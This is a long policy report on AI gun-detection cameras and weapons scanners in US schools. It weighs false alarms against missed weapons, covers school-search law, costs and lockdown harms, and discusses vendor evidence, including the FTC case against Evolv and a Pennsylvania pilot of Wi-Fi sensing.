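Sending police early means they will sometimes respond to false alarms. In the earlier example, about 1,000 false alerts a year reached the district after the first review. Sending officers toward a school each time would mean nearly three unnecessary dispatches a day, and each time the cancellation might not reach them. Districts should therefore send police early only for alerts that show threatening behavior or a clearly visible gun.

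Other steps have to happen in order. Officers should not stop a student because of a camera alert until someone has confirmed that the alert is still active and that the student matches the image. Staff can't search a hallway during a lockdown, because police may mistake them for the attacker. A lockdown has to continue until someone has established that there is no threat, even if the first camera check looks reassuring.

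A quick warning can also fail to bring a quick response. In the 2022 attack on Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, the gunman killed 19 children and two teachers. Raptor, the company that ran the school's alert system, says its logs show that a lockdown alert went out at 11:32 a.m., one minute before he entered the building. The system sent 91 critical notifications, 68 text messages and 136 emails, according to Good Morning America. A Texas House committee confirmed that at least one teacher received the alert. Raptor understood the committee to suggest that the lockdown was never successfully initiated, and disputes this. The committee also found that frequent earlier alerts, mostly about police chases in the area, had made staff respond with less urgency. Police waited more than an hour to confront the gunman.

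### When an alert justifies a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, including those by public school staff. In *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that staff can search a student without a warrant or probable cause if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will turn up evidence that the student has broken the law or a school rule. The search must also stay within what that suspicion justifies and must not be too intrusive for the student's age and sex and the seriousness of the suspected offense.

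The Court came closer to stating a probability in *Safford Unified School District v. Redding* (2009), about a strip search of a 13-year-old girl for painkillers. It described the standard for school searches as "a moderate chance" of finding evidence of wrongdoing. It has never given a percentage, but an alert that is right less than 1% of the time hardly provides a moderate chance by itself. A person's own observation is a stronger basis for a search. If an assistant principal looks at a sharp image and sees a pistol in a student's waistband, that observation can justify a search regardless of the software's score.

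Different legal rules apply to entrance scanners. State courts have generally let schools screen students with metal detectors without suspecting anyone in particular, as a California appeals court did in 1998. They reason that the screening is brief, protects everyone and gives staff little room to single people out. An alarm gives staff a reason to look for what caused it, which may mean opening a bag, but not to read the student's phone.

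Police usually need stronger grounds than school staff do to detain or search a student. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer can briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion of a crime, and can pat them down if the officer reasonably believes they are armed and dangerous. If officers use handcuffs or draw their guns when the apparent danger doesn't justify it, the stop can become an arrest, which requires probable cause. Many courts apply the looser school standard to resource officers who work with school staff, but courts are less likely to apply it when outside police lead a search.

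*Florida v. J.L.* (2000) is the court case most similar to a gun alert. An anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched a 15-year-old who fit the description and found one. The Court ruled the search unlawful because nothing showed that the caller was reliable, and it refused to make an exception for tips about guns. But it added that officials in schools may be able to make protective searches on less information than police need elsewhere.

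Unlike an anonymous caller, an AI system has a track record. Almost none of the alerts in Baltimore County needed police, which could help the students. The county could answer that people had reviewed the image before anyone called the police, though the students could point out that the last people to review it had found no gun.

In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that police can rely on another department's bulletin to make a stop if that department had reasonable suspicion when it issued the bulletin. If it did not, the stop is unlawful, though officers who relied on the bulletin in good faith may have a defense against a lawsuit. By that reasoning, the Kenwood stop could have been unlawful even if the officers are not personally liable. The outcome may depend largely on whether the principal's own view of the image counts as reasonable suspicion after trained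 reviewers had rejected the image. Maryland's constitution and statutes may also affect the outcome.

The three friends can also cite *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), in which police with a warrant to search a bar and its bartender also searched a customer. The Court ruled that being near a suspect was not enough to justify the search. Courts differ on how far officers can go to secure the companions of someone they believe is armed. The Lawyers' Committee recommends training officers to judge the evidence against each person separately, and never to stop or search anyone based on an AI alert alone. To judge each person separately, officers need to know what the image shows. If a dispatcher tells them it shows one boy holding an unclear object, they will find it harder to justify handcuffing the other three.

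## Weighing false alarms against missed weapons

A district that knows how likely an alert is to be real still has to decide what probability justifies each response. A probability that justifies opening a backpack may be far too low to justify sending armed police. The threshold for each response depends on C, the harm of responding that way when there is no threat, and B, the benefit of doing so when there is one. Both are measured relative to what staff would otherwise do.

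### The decision rule

If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the rule takes three lines to derive:

1. Taking the step brings an expected benefit of *p* × B.
2. It brings an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × C.
3. The benefit is greater than the harm when *p* > C ÷ (B + C).

If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%, as Meehl and Rosen found by counting every error equally. The more a real threat matters compared with a false alarm, the lower the threshold.

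Nobody can measure B and C exactly, but a board can state them in a common unit. The unit in the table below is the harm of one needless bag check, meaning a minute of a student's time and some embarrassment. The values are invented placeholders for a board to replace with its own.

| Step | C | B | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag check | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Armed dispatch with a lockdown | 20,000 | 100,000 | 17% |

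A B of 10,000 means the board would accept 10,000 needless bag checks to find one gun. The C for a dispatch is mostly lost time, because a 15-minute lockdown at a school with 1,000 students takes up 15,000 student-minutes. The other 5,000 units represent fear and the risk that an officer hurts someone, and many parents would set that figure much higher.

In the scanner example given earlier, about one alarm in 5,600 (0.018%) was real, which is enough to justify a bag check. At the low estimate of how often students carry guns, only one alarm in 110,000 would be real, too few to justify even that. In the camera example, 0.4% of the alerts that had passed one reviewer were real, far too few to justify a dispatch. Adding a second reviewer who saw the same image raised that to 1.9%, which is still too low. A second reviewer with new information raised it to 28%, which is high enough.

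A single threshold for both steps would fail whether it was set low or high. At 0.01%, even the camera software's unreviewed flags would qualify for a dispatch, and police would go to the district's schools 70 times a day. At 17%, staff would ignore every scanner alarm, so the scanner would not help them find any weapons.

A board that dislikes putting a number on B can instead calculate how large B would have to be to justify the checks. With one real alarm in 5,600, finding a gun has to be worth about 5,600 bag checks, or 93 hours of staff time. At the Maryland figure of $82,000 a year for a full-time employee, that time costs roughly $3,700. Many boards would pay that to get a gun out of a school, although the figure excludes the price of the scanner and the burden on students.

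### Adding up a year of false alarms

The rule covers one decision at a time. To compare whole systems, a district needs the total harm of their false alarms:

yearly harm = sum over all steps of (false alarms that reach the step × harm of the step)

The next table applies this to the version of the camera example in which two reviewers see the same image and someone then phones the school.

| Step | False alarms reaching it per year | Harm of each | Total |
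|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer looks for five seconds | 25,550 | 0.1 | 2,555 |
| Second reviewer looks for two minutes | 1,022 | 2 | 2,044 |
| Someone phones the school | 204 | 5 | 1,020 |
| Armed dispatch with a lockdown | 10 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

Ten dispatches account for 97% of the harm. Preventing one dispatch would reduce the harm by 20,000 units, while it would fall by only 1,000 if the vendor eliminated 10,000 flags that the first reviewer would have dismissed.

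Small harms can also add up. In the scanner example, a district with 20,000 students had 180,000 needless bag checks a year, or nine units of harm per student. The camera district has about 110,000 students, so its total is less than two units per student. By these values, scanners that never bring police to a school can do more harm per student than cameras that occasionally do.

The sum counts 100 bag checks of one student the same as one check for each of 100 students. That is probably wrong, since a student whom staff search every morning may feel accused in a way the others do not. A district should also look at how its false alarms are distributed among students.

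### Lockdowns

One in five US students has been through a school lockdown by middle school, according to a study reported in *School Lockdowns Are Common* (Walsh, 2026), and lockdowns are more common in some kinds of schools than in others. *Changes in Youth Mental Health Following a School Lockdown*, by Hullenaar, Fisher and colleagues, reported nearly the same share. Of 10,049 children in a large national study of adolescent development, 20.3% had experienced a lockdown over violence or a shooting, 39.3% of them in the past year.

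That means about 8% of the children had a recent lockdown. In an older count, The Washington Post found that more than 4 million students, also about 8% of public school enrollment, went through at least one lockdown in a single school year, according to PBS News Hour's *Last school year, 4 million students were on lockdown*. Most of these lockdowns followed a perceived gun or other violent threat. One girl became afraid of recess afterward because she might not get inside in time if someone started shooting, according to the Post article reprinted by TribLive.

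Hullenaar and colleagues compared children who had a lockdown in the past year with children who had never had one, using a standard checklist of symptoms:

| Symptoms | Average increase | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 0.20 | 0.01 to 0.38 |
| Physical complaints without a clear medical cause | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.38 |
| Stress | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.56 |

The increases appear to be in points on the checklist, which would make them small on average, and the one for anxiety is barely distinguishable from zero. But some children may suffer much more than the average. Among those with a recent lockdown, children with symptoms of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in the clinical range had about twice the odds of saying that it had affected them, and children with clinical levels of stress had almost three times the odds. De Leon (2025) concludes in *New Study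 Links School Lockdowns to Student Mental Health Challenges* that schools should identify vulnerable students in advance and offer every student support after a lockdown.

This kind of study cannot prove that the lockdowns caused the symptoms. *From school climate to brain development*, a review of research on the same group of children, points out that stressful experiences at school rarely occur alone. A child who has been through a lockdown may also face bullying or a violent neighborhood. The study also did not examine false alarms separately. Students hiding in a dark classroom do not know whether the gun is real, so a false alarm may frighten them as much as a real threat until the all-clear.

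Practice may not make a lockdown harmless either. Research is mixed on whether even drills cause distress, according to *Drills or Distress?*.

### Armed stops and searches

A student who only watches a police stop may also be affected by it. *School Policing, School Discipline, and Depressive Symptoms Among 15-Year-Old Adolescents* (Perryman, 2026) used data from a study that has followed children from large US cities since birth. Teenagers who had seen school police stop another student had more symptoms of depression, even after Perryman adjusted for school climate. The difference (0.43) was larger than for teenagers who had been suspended or expelled (0.29). The mere presence of police officers or security guards at the school made no detectable difference.

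If that pattern is causal, most of the harm a district counts from false alarms comes from what officers do, and it grows with the number of students watching. Stopping one student in a crowded cafeteria could affect a hundred others. But the pattern could also arise because depressed teenagers notice or remember police stops more, or because schools where police often stop students have other problems that Perryman's adjustments did not capture.

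The worst outcome of a false alarm is that an officer shoots a student. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that false reports create dangerous situations when armed police arrive looking for a shooter. Taki Allen, the student handcuffed at Kenwood, later said that his first thought was "was I about to die?", according to Ray and Boitey. In the cases described here, police did not kill a student after an AI alert, but there have been too few dispatches to show that the risk is low. If one in 10,000 dispatches led to a death, a district would have to observe about 30,000 dispatches to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

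A single bag search does much less harm, but a search for a gun may turn up a vape or a pocketknife and end in a suspension. Clarence Okoh, a civil rights lawyer at TechTonic Justice, told Undark that detectors are "reasonable-suspicion, probable-cause generating machines", because each alarm gives an official a reason to search. A district should count any discipline that follows from a false gun alarm, since the alarm was the only reason for the search.

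### Lost class time and ignored alarms

A one-minute bag check takes little class time if students arrive early, but a lockdown stops every class at once. Ten 15-minute lockdowns, each at a school with 1,000 students, take up 2,500 student-hours, and few classes will resume immediately afterward.

Students may learn less in heavily monitored schools. Undark reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Washington University in St. Louis found lower math scores and college enrollment among students at schools with more surveillance, including cameras and metal detectors. Violence may explain part of the link, since a more violent school has more reason to buy the equipment and more trouble teaching.

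False alarms can also make real alerts less useful. Klinger warned of "alarm fatigue". At Uvalde, frequent alerts had similarly dulled the staff's response. In the decision rule, fatigue reduces B. If slow responses halve the good a real alert does, the threshold for a dispatch in the example rises from 17% to 29%, and the alerts that were real 28% of the time no longer justify one.

### Who bears the harm

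Ray and Boitey cite 2025 research that found surveillance technology more often in large, urban high schools with higher shares of minority and low-income students. Even if the software makes mistakes equally often about everyone, a group of students that is twice as likely as another to attend a school with the software will experience roughly twice as many false alarms. ZeroEyes told Undark that its product carries no risk of bias based on skin color because it does not use facial recognition, but that would not prevent this difference.

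The police response to an alert can widen the gap. *Handcuffs in Hallways*, a CBS News analysis of federal data on arrests in elementary schools, found that Black children and children with disabilities are arrested disproportionately often. If officers respond to false gun alerts in the same way, these students will be harmed more by each alert, as well as seeing more of them.

However, the students who face the most surveillance may also need the most protection. In a survey that Ray and Boitey cite, only 37% of Black and 40% of Hispanic secondary students agreed that they were safe from violence at school, compared with 53% of white students. A scanner that fails the test at one school can pass it at another where more students carry guns. That could justify scanners at some schools but not others, provided the district bases each decision on evidence about weapons at the school, not on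 the school's racial makeup.

### From a detection to a life saved

Finding a gun and preventing a shooting are different benefits. Few students who carry a gun plan an attack, so most of the guns that scanners find would never have been fired at school. Finding these guns still has value, because one could have gone off by accident or been drawn in a fight.

Visual gun detection can only work after someone has taken out a gun, and many things have to go right for it to prevent injuries. The table continues the earlier examples, and the figures in its last three rows are invented.

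| What has to happen | Chance, if everything above it has happened |
|---|---|
| The gun comes into view of a camera running the software | 40% |
| The software flags it | 90% |
| Two reviewers confirm it | 90% |
| The alert reaches people who act on it | 90% |
| They have enough time before the first shot | 30% |
| What they do prevents the shooting | 50% |

Multiplying these gives about 4%, so the software would prevent one shooting in 23. If every US public school had it, it would prevent one or two of the roughly 30 shootings a year that Education Week counts. Baltimore County's three-year camera contract costs about $8 per student per year. At that price, covering the whole country would cost nearly $400 million a year, or about $300 million for each shooting prevented. If staff had enough time to act in 60% of cases and always succeeded, the cost per shooting prevented would fall to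 about $75 million. Neither figure includes the benefit of getting medical help to the wounded sooner, or any benefit from deterring people from bringing a gun.

The last row is especially doubtful, because armed help does not reliably limit deaths and injuries. *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries* examined 133 school shootings and attempted shootings from 1980 to 2019. After adjusting for features of the school and the attack, injuries were not significantly lower where an armed guard was present, and the rate of deaths was 2.83 times as high. Guards may not have caused the extra deaths, since schools at greater risk may be more likely to hire them. But the result does not support the idea that an armed guard's presence is enough to protect people.

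No one has shown that AI detection has prevented a school shooting. Even older security measures are largely untested for their effect on school shootings, according to *Protocol for a nationwide case-control study of firearm violence prevention tactics*. A case-control study compares schools that had a shooting with similar schools that did not, which makes it practical for rare events. *What Will It Take to Prevent School Shootings?* (Craig, 2026) reports that Columbia University researchers are leading a nationwide investigation into whether such measures work.

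The evidence on keeping weapons out is only slightly better. In *Securing schools, protecting minds*, Stilwell, Guzmán and colleagues (2025) searched for studies from 2005 to 2025 that tested ways to reduce weapon carrying in US schools. Only two qualified, one on random searches with metal detectors and one on an anonymous tip line. Both reported limited positive results. Granite School District in Utah told KSL that its Evolv scanners were an "effective deterrent" and that fewer weapons came onto campus after they arrived (*FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*). Other changes at the same time could also explain the drop.

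B could be large if a system works, even if the evidence that it works is weak. School shootings also harm the students who survive them. Survivors were 28.6% more likely than comparable students to be chronically absent and more than twice as likely to repeat a grade, according to Kellogg Insight's *The Enduring Cost of Gun Violence at School*. The researchers also followed students from eight Texas high schools where shootings took place between 1998 and 2006, and found lower employment and earnings in their mid-twenties. Preventing even a shooting that kills nobody could therefore benefit hundreds of students for years.

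### Utica raises the sensitivity

The school district in Utica, New York, had to weigh false alarms against missed weapons after a stabbing by a student. It had installed Evolv scanners in 2022 for $3.7 million, according to *Scanner Sees Guns, Misses Knives*, which summarizes a BBC report. The stabbing took place at Proctor High School on October 31 of that year, after a scanner missed the student's hunting knife. The district's investigation found that the scanners had already missed knives three times.

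The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said in its summary of a complaint against Evolv that school officials increased the scanner's sensitivity after it missed the seven-inch knife, "prompting a 50% false alarm rate". KSL and Gizmodo, citing the complaint, report that the rate had doubled, so it must have been about 25% before. These are allegations, which Evolv settled before any trial.

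At a 50% false alarm rate, a high school with 1,000 students would have about 500 needless checks every morning. Four employees who each took a minute per check would need more than two hours. An alarm would also be weak evidence that a student had a knife. Even if the scanner caught every knife, a student with one would be only twice as likely to set it off as a student without one.

The district could have done almost as well without a scanner, because checking a random half of the students would find about half of the knives. In a 2021 test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, Evolv's scanner detected 42% of knives. Suppose Utica's scanner caught the same share before the change and 60% afterward, and that five of the 1,000 students carried a knife. At the old setting, staff would find one knife for about every 120 false alarms. The change would add 250 false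 alarms a day and find about one more knife, so the extra checks would be less than half as likely to find a knife as the original ones.

Proctor replaced the scanners with ordinary metal detectors. Twelve other schools in the district kept theirs because, leaders said, replacing them would cost too much. In 2023, Evolv introduced a setting meant to detect more knives, but told customers it would still miss some, cause more false alarms and possibly require more staff. Stabbings at schools with scanners continued, including one in Columbus, Ohio, in April 2023, according to NBC Chicago.

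The Utica case is weak evidence against scanners as gun detectors, since the 2021 test found that Evolv's scanner caught every gun. But a district that wants to stop stabbings cannot rely on results for guns, and raising the sensitivity may make the scanner little better than chance.

### "Better to dispatch"

After police searched a Florida school for a gunman and found a boy with a clarinet, ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo told The Washington Post that it had been "better to dispatch" police than not. He added that customers want to be alerted if there is "a fraction of a doubt". Stated in full, the argument seems to need five premises:

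1. The image looked like a person about to shoot.
2. Missing a real shooter is far worse than sending police for nothing.
3. The analyst had to choose between sending police and doing nothing.
4. An unnecessary dispatch does little harm.
5. School officials want the company to lean toward sending alerts.

The image may well have looked threatening, but it was not strong evidence of a shooter if costumes, props and instruments produce such images more often than attackers do. How strong the evidence was depends on how often similar alerts have turned out to be real. The generous guess given earlier was that 21% of ZeroEyes' notifications involved a real or fake gun. If most of those guns were real and in the wrong hands, the company's alerts could come close to the 17% threshold in the example, which ZeroEyes has the records to check.

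Missing a shooter is clearly worse than a false alarm, so the threshold for sending police is well below 50%, though still above zero. If one alert in 100 is real, sending police is worthwhile only if the benefit of a correct dispatch is at least 99 times the harm of a false one. That benefit includes only the deaths and injuries the dispatch would prevent, and in many shootings the police arrive too late to prevent any. The benefit may therefore fall short of 99 times the harm even if, as a supporter could reasonably argue, a massacre is more than 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

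The weakest premise is that the only alternative was to do nothing, because the analyst could have alerted the school and asked someone to check another camera while officers were on their way. If that check takes two minutes and the police need six to arrive, it doesn't delay them. Telling officers that the report of a gunman is uncertain and still being checked, rather than confirmed, keeps nearly all the benefit of sending them and avoids much of the harm, as long as any correction reaches them.

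No one was hurt in Florida, but one case does not show that dispatches are harmless. The school still went into lockdown, which may have affected some students for longer than others.

Alaimo is probably right about what officials want. A superintendent who ignores a real gun will lose far more than one who locks down a school over a clarinet, and a vendor's reputation will also suffer more from a missed gun than from a false alarm. Students bear most of the harm from false alarms but have no say in the alert threshold. The officials' preference would carry more weight if the company had told them how many false alerts to expect and they had asked families before accepting that number.

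Alaimo's defense therefore works best for a single analyst who had seconds to judge a bad image. As a general policy, sending police on "a fraction of a doubt" would be justified only if false dispatches did very little harm or nobody could check the alert on the way.

### What else the money could buy

A system can do more good than harm and still be a poor purchase if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Max Schachter, who leads Safe Schools for Alex and whose son Alex died in the Parkland shooting, makes this argument. Nashville's district approved more than $1 million for the camera software that did not detect the gun at Antioch High School, though it reacted to responding officers' guns. Schachter argues that the money could have paid for counselors, a school psychologist or a threat assessment coordinator, who might have noticed the warning signs months earlier. He also worries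 that a district with an expensive system will think it is already protected.

The Maryland staff cost gives a rough idea of the alternatives:

| Purchase | Reported cost | Equivalent in full-time staff for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software, Nashville | More than $1 million | 12 |
| Evolv scanners, Utica | $3.7 million | 45 |
| Evolv scanners, Gwinnett County | About $20 million | 244 |

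The equipment lasts several years. If Utica's scanners lasted five, the money spent on them could have paid for about nine employees a year over that time. Psychologists may also cost more than the average employee.

Schools could also choose a cheaper device. Evolv's contracts cost about five times as much as traditional metal detectors, according to the digital rights group EFF, and one Kentucky district spent $17 million. But staff often cost more than the device. Granite pays $280,000 for a four-year lease and $250,000 a year for security staff, so staff account for almost four-fifths of its annual cost. Metal detectors would also need staff, and could need more if keys and phones set off more alarms.

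The alternatives need the same scrutiny as the scanners. Sandy Hook Promise's *20 Planned School Shootings Prevented and the Ordinary Days Saved* (2026) credits the organization's own training and anonymous tip line with preventing 20 attacks, but nobody can know how many of the plans would have ended in a shooting. Still, a tip line can reveal a plan before anyone brings a gun to school, giving adults days rather than seconds to respond. Threat assessment has somewhat stronger support from the randomized trial described earlier, although that trial did not show that it prevents shootings.

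A district that already owns a system should compare only future costs. Granite, for example, would have to compare the good its scanners do each year, minus the harm of false alarms, with the good done by the roughly four employees it could hire for $320,000.

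## Evidence to demand before buying and while the system runs

A district needs performance figures to weigh a system's benefits against its harms, and most of these come from the company selling the system. In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Evolv over such figures.

### The FTC's case against Evolv

Evolv advertised that its Express scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. It also claimed that Express was faster and more accurate than metal detectors, gave fewer false alarms and cut labor costs by 70%. The FTC alleged that these claims were false or misleading, and its commissioners voted 5–0 to sue.

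The complaint describes a trade-off between detection and false alarms, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). At average settings, Express did not reliably detect guns and knives. At higher settings, it detected them more reliably but produced false alarm rates as high as the 50% in Utica, which removed much of its advantage over a metal detector. EFF reports that the complaint also describes the term "weapons detection" as only a marketing distinction, because Express detects only metallic objects.

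Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It said the FTC "did not challenge the core efficacy" of its products and had objected only to past marketing, according to NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities*. Evolv's statement is hard to reconcile with the allegation about missed guns, although no court ruled on that allegation.

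A federal magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. Its text, in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), lets Evolv make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labor costs and test results only if the claims aren't misleading and Evolv already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have gathered and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. The order sets no minimum number of trials. It also doesn't require Evolv to publish its evidence, so a school still has to ask for it.

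Some schools that had signed contracts between April 2022 and June 2023 could also cancel them within 60 days. The offer excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, added scanners more than 45 days after first using them, or run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying. Evolv (2025) counted 65 eligible customers with 237 scanners. Five of them, with 24 scanners in total, canceled, and four others bought more.

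Evolv presented the 92% who stayed as a sign of satisfaction, and it is some evidence of that, since an unhappy district could leave without penalty. But a district that left would get no refund for past payments and would need another way to screen people at the door. All five that left asked to keep their scanners until the end of the school year. Customers also rarely learn about the weapons a scanner misses.

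The order doesn't explain why it excluded districts that had run a pilot, but the reason is presumably that they had already had a chance to check Evolv's claims. A badly designed pilot could therefore teach a district little about the product and still weaken its later complaint that the vendor misled it.

### A test that the vendor helped design

The FTC's second charge concerned a 2021 test of Express at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security. Evolv advertised the center as a "fully independent third party". According to Ferguson, the complaint alleges that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored luncheons at the center's conferences. Louisville Public Media's *N.Y. student sues company that makes JCPS' new weapons detectors* reports that Evolv also paid for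 the report and that its executives could edit findings about knives. It credits the research firm IPVM with discovering this.

Evolv released a 25-page report in 2022 in which Express performed relatively well. IPVM then received a 52-page version by mistake, through a public records request. NBC Chicago reports that in the longer version, Express missed two very small handguns on two passes and detected only 58% of knives. Other accounts say it caught every gun but only 42% of knives. The longer report contradicts the claim about guns, and 42% is probably the share of knives it missed.

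A test paid for by the vendor can still be useful, and drug companies routinely fund trials of their own drugs. But the test is harder to trust if the vendor can also choose the weapons, adjust the settings or decide which results to publish. A board should ask who did each of these things and whether a longer version of the report exists.

### What to request from the vendor

The requests below cover the figures that a district needs for the calculations in earlier sections.

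| Request | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity for each type of weapon, with the number of tries | A good average can hide a small pistol or a knife that the product usually misses |
| For cameras, sensitivity by distance, lighting and camera angle | A gun held up to a camera in good light is the easiest case |
| The setting used for each result | A vendor could quote detection at a high setting and false alarms at a low one |
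| False alarms per 1,000 scans or per camera-day in working schools | Test volunteers may not carry binders, laptops and band instruments |
| Counts of flags, alerts and dispatches, with the number that were real at each stage | They separate the software's performance from the reviewers' |
| All known misses, including those that customers reported | A list of successful detections cannot show sensitivity |
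| The full test report, and who paid for it, designed it and could edit it | The published version may leave out bad results |

Vendors can reasonably object that a public list of the weapons they miss would help attackers. A district can address this by having its security adviser read the detailed results under a confidentiality agreement. False alarm rates don't need the same protection, because knowing how often a scanner flags a water bottle is of little use to an attacker.

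If a vendor refuses to provide evidence, other districts may have useful records. Rockford, Illinois, spent more than $2.5 million on Evolv scanners for five high schools. Data the district shared with NBC Chicago showed that the scanners found five knives and repeatedly gave false alarms on laptops. The scanners' records should also contain the counts needed to calculate a false alarm rate.

### What a federal award shows

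Evolv, Omnilert and ZeroEyes all advertise an award from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that encourages companies to sell anti-terrorism technology by limiting their liability. DHS's *Approved Technologies* lists two levels of award, designation and certification. Both give a company legal protection if a terrorist attack occurs where its product is in use.

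Omnilert says DHS gives the SAFETY Act designation only to technologies that "have been thoroughly tested and can prove their effectiveness", according to Security Sales & Integration's *Omnilert's AI Gun Detection Receives SAFETY Act Designation* (2025). Reviewers do consider effectiveness, but GTSC's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012), from an association of government contractors, lists the first criterion as prior use by the US government or demonstrated "utility and effectiveness". Other criteria concern lawsuits, such as whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large risk of them and would probably hold back the product without protection.

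ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo described the benefit more modestly, saying that the designation limits the liability of customers such as schools in an act related to terrorism, according to Urgent Communications' *ZeroEyes earns key DHS designation, reducing legal liability for customers*. The designation would therefore be little help to a school sued because police handcuffed a student over a bag of chips, since that incident doesn't involve terrorism.

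The award also gives a buyer no sensitivity or false alarm rate for schools. Omnilert announced its designation six months before the false alarm at Kenwood High School, and Evolv was still advertising its designation four months after the FTC sued the company.

Technical standards can be more informative, but only about the conditions they cover. The US National Institute of Justice's standard for walk-through metal detectors dates from 2003. A machine that passes such a standard has detected particular objects under particular conditions. The result doesn't apply to software that judges camera images, and a district can't use it to predict how often a machine will stop students with laptops. If a vendor says its product meets a standard, the district should ask for the edition, the test report and the setting the laboratory used.

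### How many trials are enough

A scanner can pass a test without errors and still miss guns in use. By the rule of three, a perfect score in 300 independent trials is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 1%, because a scanner that misses 1% of guns has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of catching all 300.

| What the buyer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if there is one error |
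|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Sensitivity above 99% | 299 | 473 |
| Fewer than 1 false alarm per 1,000 scans | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| Fewer than 1 false alarm per 100,000 scans | about 300,000 | about 474,000 |

A district that scans 20,000 students a day could complete 300,000 scans in 15 school days, while a single school with 1,000 students would need 300 school days, which is well over a year.

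It takes far less work to show that a scanner is bad than to show that it is good. If 40 of 1,000 students set it off on the first morning, the false alarm rate is probably between 3% and 5%. That morning's data would be enough to disprove the vendor's claim of 1 in 100,000.

The arithmetic holds only if the trials are independent, and many are not. Walking the same pistol through the same scanner 300 times in the same backpack mostly tests one case. If a district divides 300 trials among ten combinations of gun and hiding place, each combination gets 30. Detecting the gun in all 30 would rule out only miss rates above roughly 10% for that combination.

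Students also repeat themselves, because they carry much the same things every day. Statisticians adjust for this with a simple formula:

effective number of scans = total scans ÷ [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *m* is the number of scans per student, and *r* measures how alike one student's results are from day to day, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 1,000 students each walk through the scanner 20 times and *r* is 0.5, the 20,000 scans provide only as much information as about 1,900 independent scans. The district would therefore learn more from adding a second school than from adding a second month at the first.

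### Hempfield's trial of Wi-Fi sensing

Hempfield Area High School, in western Pennsylvania, recently tested Wi-AI, a new kind of detector that uses Wi-Fi signals to look for concealed guns. CurvePoint, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the system. Small sensors near the doors measure how people and the things they carry disturb the radio waves, and software looks for patterns that resemble a weapon.

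CurvePoint planned to test its AI weapon detector in 15 districts until about April 2026 and sign contracts only if the detector met certain performance targets, according to *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025). Installation was free, and Hempfield's board approved a fee of $60,000 a year for the first three years. CurvePoint installed the system at five doorways in December 2025. Its chief executive, Skip Smith, said that the system had achieved 95% accuracy and a 4% false positive rate in laboratory tests, but that in a real school it might encounter weapons and hiding methods it had not learned to recognize.

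The school had turned Wi-AI off by November 2026. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," Superintendent Mark Holtzman told the television station WTAE. Smith blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency" and said that Hempfield had been a test site rather than an operational deployment.

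Much of this went well. The school never depended on Wi-AI, because it kept using its existing OpenGate walk-through detectors. The district will get its money back, and other districts have learned something about the product. Hempfield has since chosen more OpenGate detectors, and in September 2026 it was adding them at all five of its elementary schools for $121,000, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026).

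The weak point was the target, which Wi-AI could have met and still been a poor choice as a school's main security system. CurvePoint had promised its first schools 95% accuracy on weapons, with a false positive rate that Smith put at under 4%, according to StateScoop. With exactly 95% sensitivity and a 4% false alarm rate, Wi-AI would have given a school of 1,000 students about 40 false alarms every morning. If one student-day in 100,000 involved a gun, about one alarm in 4,200 would have been real.

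It's also unclear whether Holtzman's 95% meant the share of all students the system judged correctly or the share of test guns it detected. Separate counts of false alarms and guns detected would have been much more useful to the next district.

### Running a trial in the district's own buildings

A trial has to measure false alarms on ordinary school days, with students in the building. It has to measure missed weapons separately, by having someone bring in test weapons, which should happen only when students are away.

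For cameras, the first part can run silently. The software records its flags but cannot lock doors, message principals or contact police. The district still needs someone to watch the flags as they arrive and call 911 if an image shows a gun. Everyone else works as if the software were not there. Reviewers then label each flag, and a second person checks a sample of the labels.

Entrance scanners cannot run silently in the same way, because staff would have to let flagged students walk in unchecked. The district can instead keep its existing screening and record the new scanner's flags alongside it, or have staff check each flagged bag without involving police. Message monitoring is even harder to test silently. A flagged message may come from a suicidal student, so a counselor has to read the flags promptly even during a trial. The district can also test the software on old messages from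 cases that staff have already resolved.

The staged part of the test should take place on a weekend or holiday. Police and 911 dispatchers need to know the time and place in advance, and a safety officer should be able to stop the test at once. Signs at the entrances should warn anyone who arrives unexpectedly. The organizers should disconnect all automatic notifications, then count the replicas in and out of the building. Nobody should carry a replica outside where a neighbor could see it.

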